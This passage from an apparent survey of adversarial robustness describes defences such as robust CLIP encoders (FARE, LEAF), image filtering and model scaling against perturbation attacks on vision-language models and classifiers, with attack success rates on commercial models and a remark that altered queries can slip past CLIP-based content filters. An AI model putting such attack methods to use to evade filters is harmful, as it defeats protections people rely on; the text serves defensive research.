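*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that simple transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, because commercial models differ more from the encoders that attackers use. Its tests on commercial models, including GPT-5.4, therefore combine several encoders and randomly vary the image during the search.

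### Making the encoders robust

Developers can train an image encoder to resist perturbations before they build it into a larger model. An earlier method trained CLIP to label altered images correctly, but the resulting encoder did poorly on other image datasets and made vision-language models less accurate. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a method called FARE, which tries to keep the vectors of altered images close to those of the original encoder. With g₀ for the original image encoder and g for the new one, training minimises

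max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖₂²

averaged over the training images. Because the new encoder produces almost the same vectors for unaltered images, it can replace the old one without retraining the rest of the model.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended this idea to CLIP's text encoder in 2025. Their training method, LEAF, alters each caption by trying a space at each of 50 random positions and keeping the position that moves the caption's vector furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Altering 128 captions took about 3 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack, and the resulting encoders were almost equally robust.

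Like HotFlip, LEAF rejects edits that create a new word. This rule also protects CLIP's accuracy on images, because CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with text. Without the rule, training the text encoder reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%.

The next table gives results for the smallest of the three CLIP models. The image attack had a budget of 2/255, and the text attack could change one character of a news report that CLIP classified by topic.

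| Robust encoders | Images, unaltered | Images, attacked | News, unaltered | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Using robust encoders for both images and text lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.8 percentage points but raised accuracy on unaltered news reports. The drop on images was 0.4 points for the middle-sized model and 5.8 points for the largest.

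A robust text encoder also helps CLIP find the right picture when the description has been altered. Abad Rocamora and colleagues altered 1,000 queries to make them resemble an unrelated text. With two characters changed, the smallest model ranked the right picture first for 30.7% of queries with its ordinary encoder and 40.2% with the robust one. On unaltered queries, the scores were 49.1% and 48.7%. Content filters that use CLIP to find unwanted pictures could miss them if the query is altered in this way.

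Robust text encoders also help image generators. Stable Diffusion XL uses two CLIP text encoders to interpret a prompt. In a test that changed two characters in each of five captions, the ordinary generator produced unrelated pictures for two of them. With robust encoders, all five pictures resembled the originals, though some had errors such as the wrong number of objects.

FARE and LEAF were trained separately, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test an attacker who alters image and text together. The image perturbation limit was also 2/255, an eighth of the 16/255 used against commercial models, so these results don't show that a robust encoder would stop those attacks.

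### Filtering the image

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also applied simple filters to 50 altered pictures before giving them to GPT-5. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 94%. JPEG compression left the rate between 90% and 96%, and resizing left it at 94% or 96%. Random noise reduced it to 68%, a median filter to 64% and averaging neighbouring pixels to 56%.

The attack still succeeded on more than half the pictures, although it hadn't been designed to survive these filters. An attacker who knew about them could probably do better, as with feature squeezing.

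### Does a larger language model resist better?

A larger language model isn't automatically more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Their main attack appends ten tokens to a text, using gradients to choose them, much as HotFlip does to rank letter swaps. This threat model differs from typos or synonyms because the original words stay unchanged and a reader can see the addition.

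On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews, but not on spam.

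Small and large models were about equally accurate on unaltered spam messages, at 98% to 99.5%, so a developer couldn't tell from clean accuracy which size is more robust.

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers of different sizes in rounds of 1,000 examples and found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. The larger models were also often more robust to a type of attack not used in training. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, so the larger models still needed more computation overall for the same gain in robustness.

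The attacker still had the advantage at every model size tested, because attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large, adversarially trained models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They extrapolate this from models with at most about 12 billion weights.

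### Does longer reasoning help?

Some models can work through a problem at length before answering. Howe and colleagues cite a January 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, which suggests that giving models more computation to do this can reliably improve robustness.

The October 2026 tests on images are less encouraging. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended thinking, against the version of their attack that never queries the target. The attack succeeded 60% of the time with extended thinking and 64% without. With 100 pictures in each test, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

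The average similarity between Claude's answers and the target description still fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with extended thinking, so its errors may have been less complete. The same attack succeeded 81% of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 57% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on, but neither model was tested without reasoning.

One possible explanation is that reasoning starts from image vectors that the perturbation has already changed. A model can look for contradictions in a text, but if its encoder represents a pizza as elephants, it may have little other information to check that against. The question remains open for the newest commercial models, because Shahgir and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to low.
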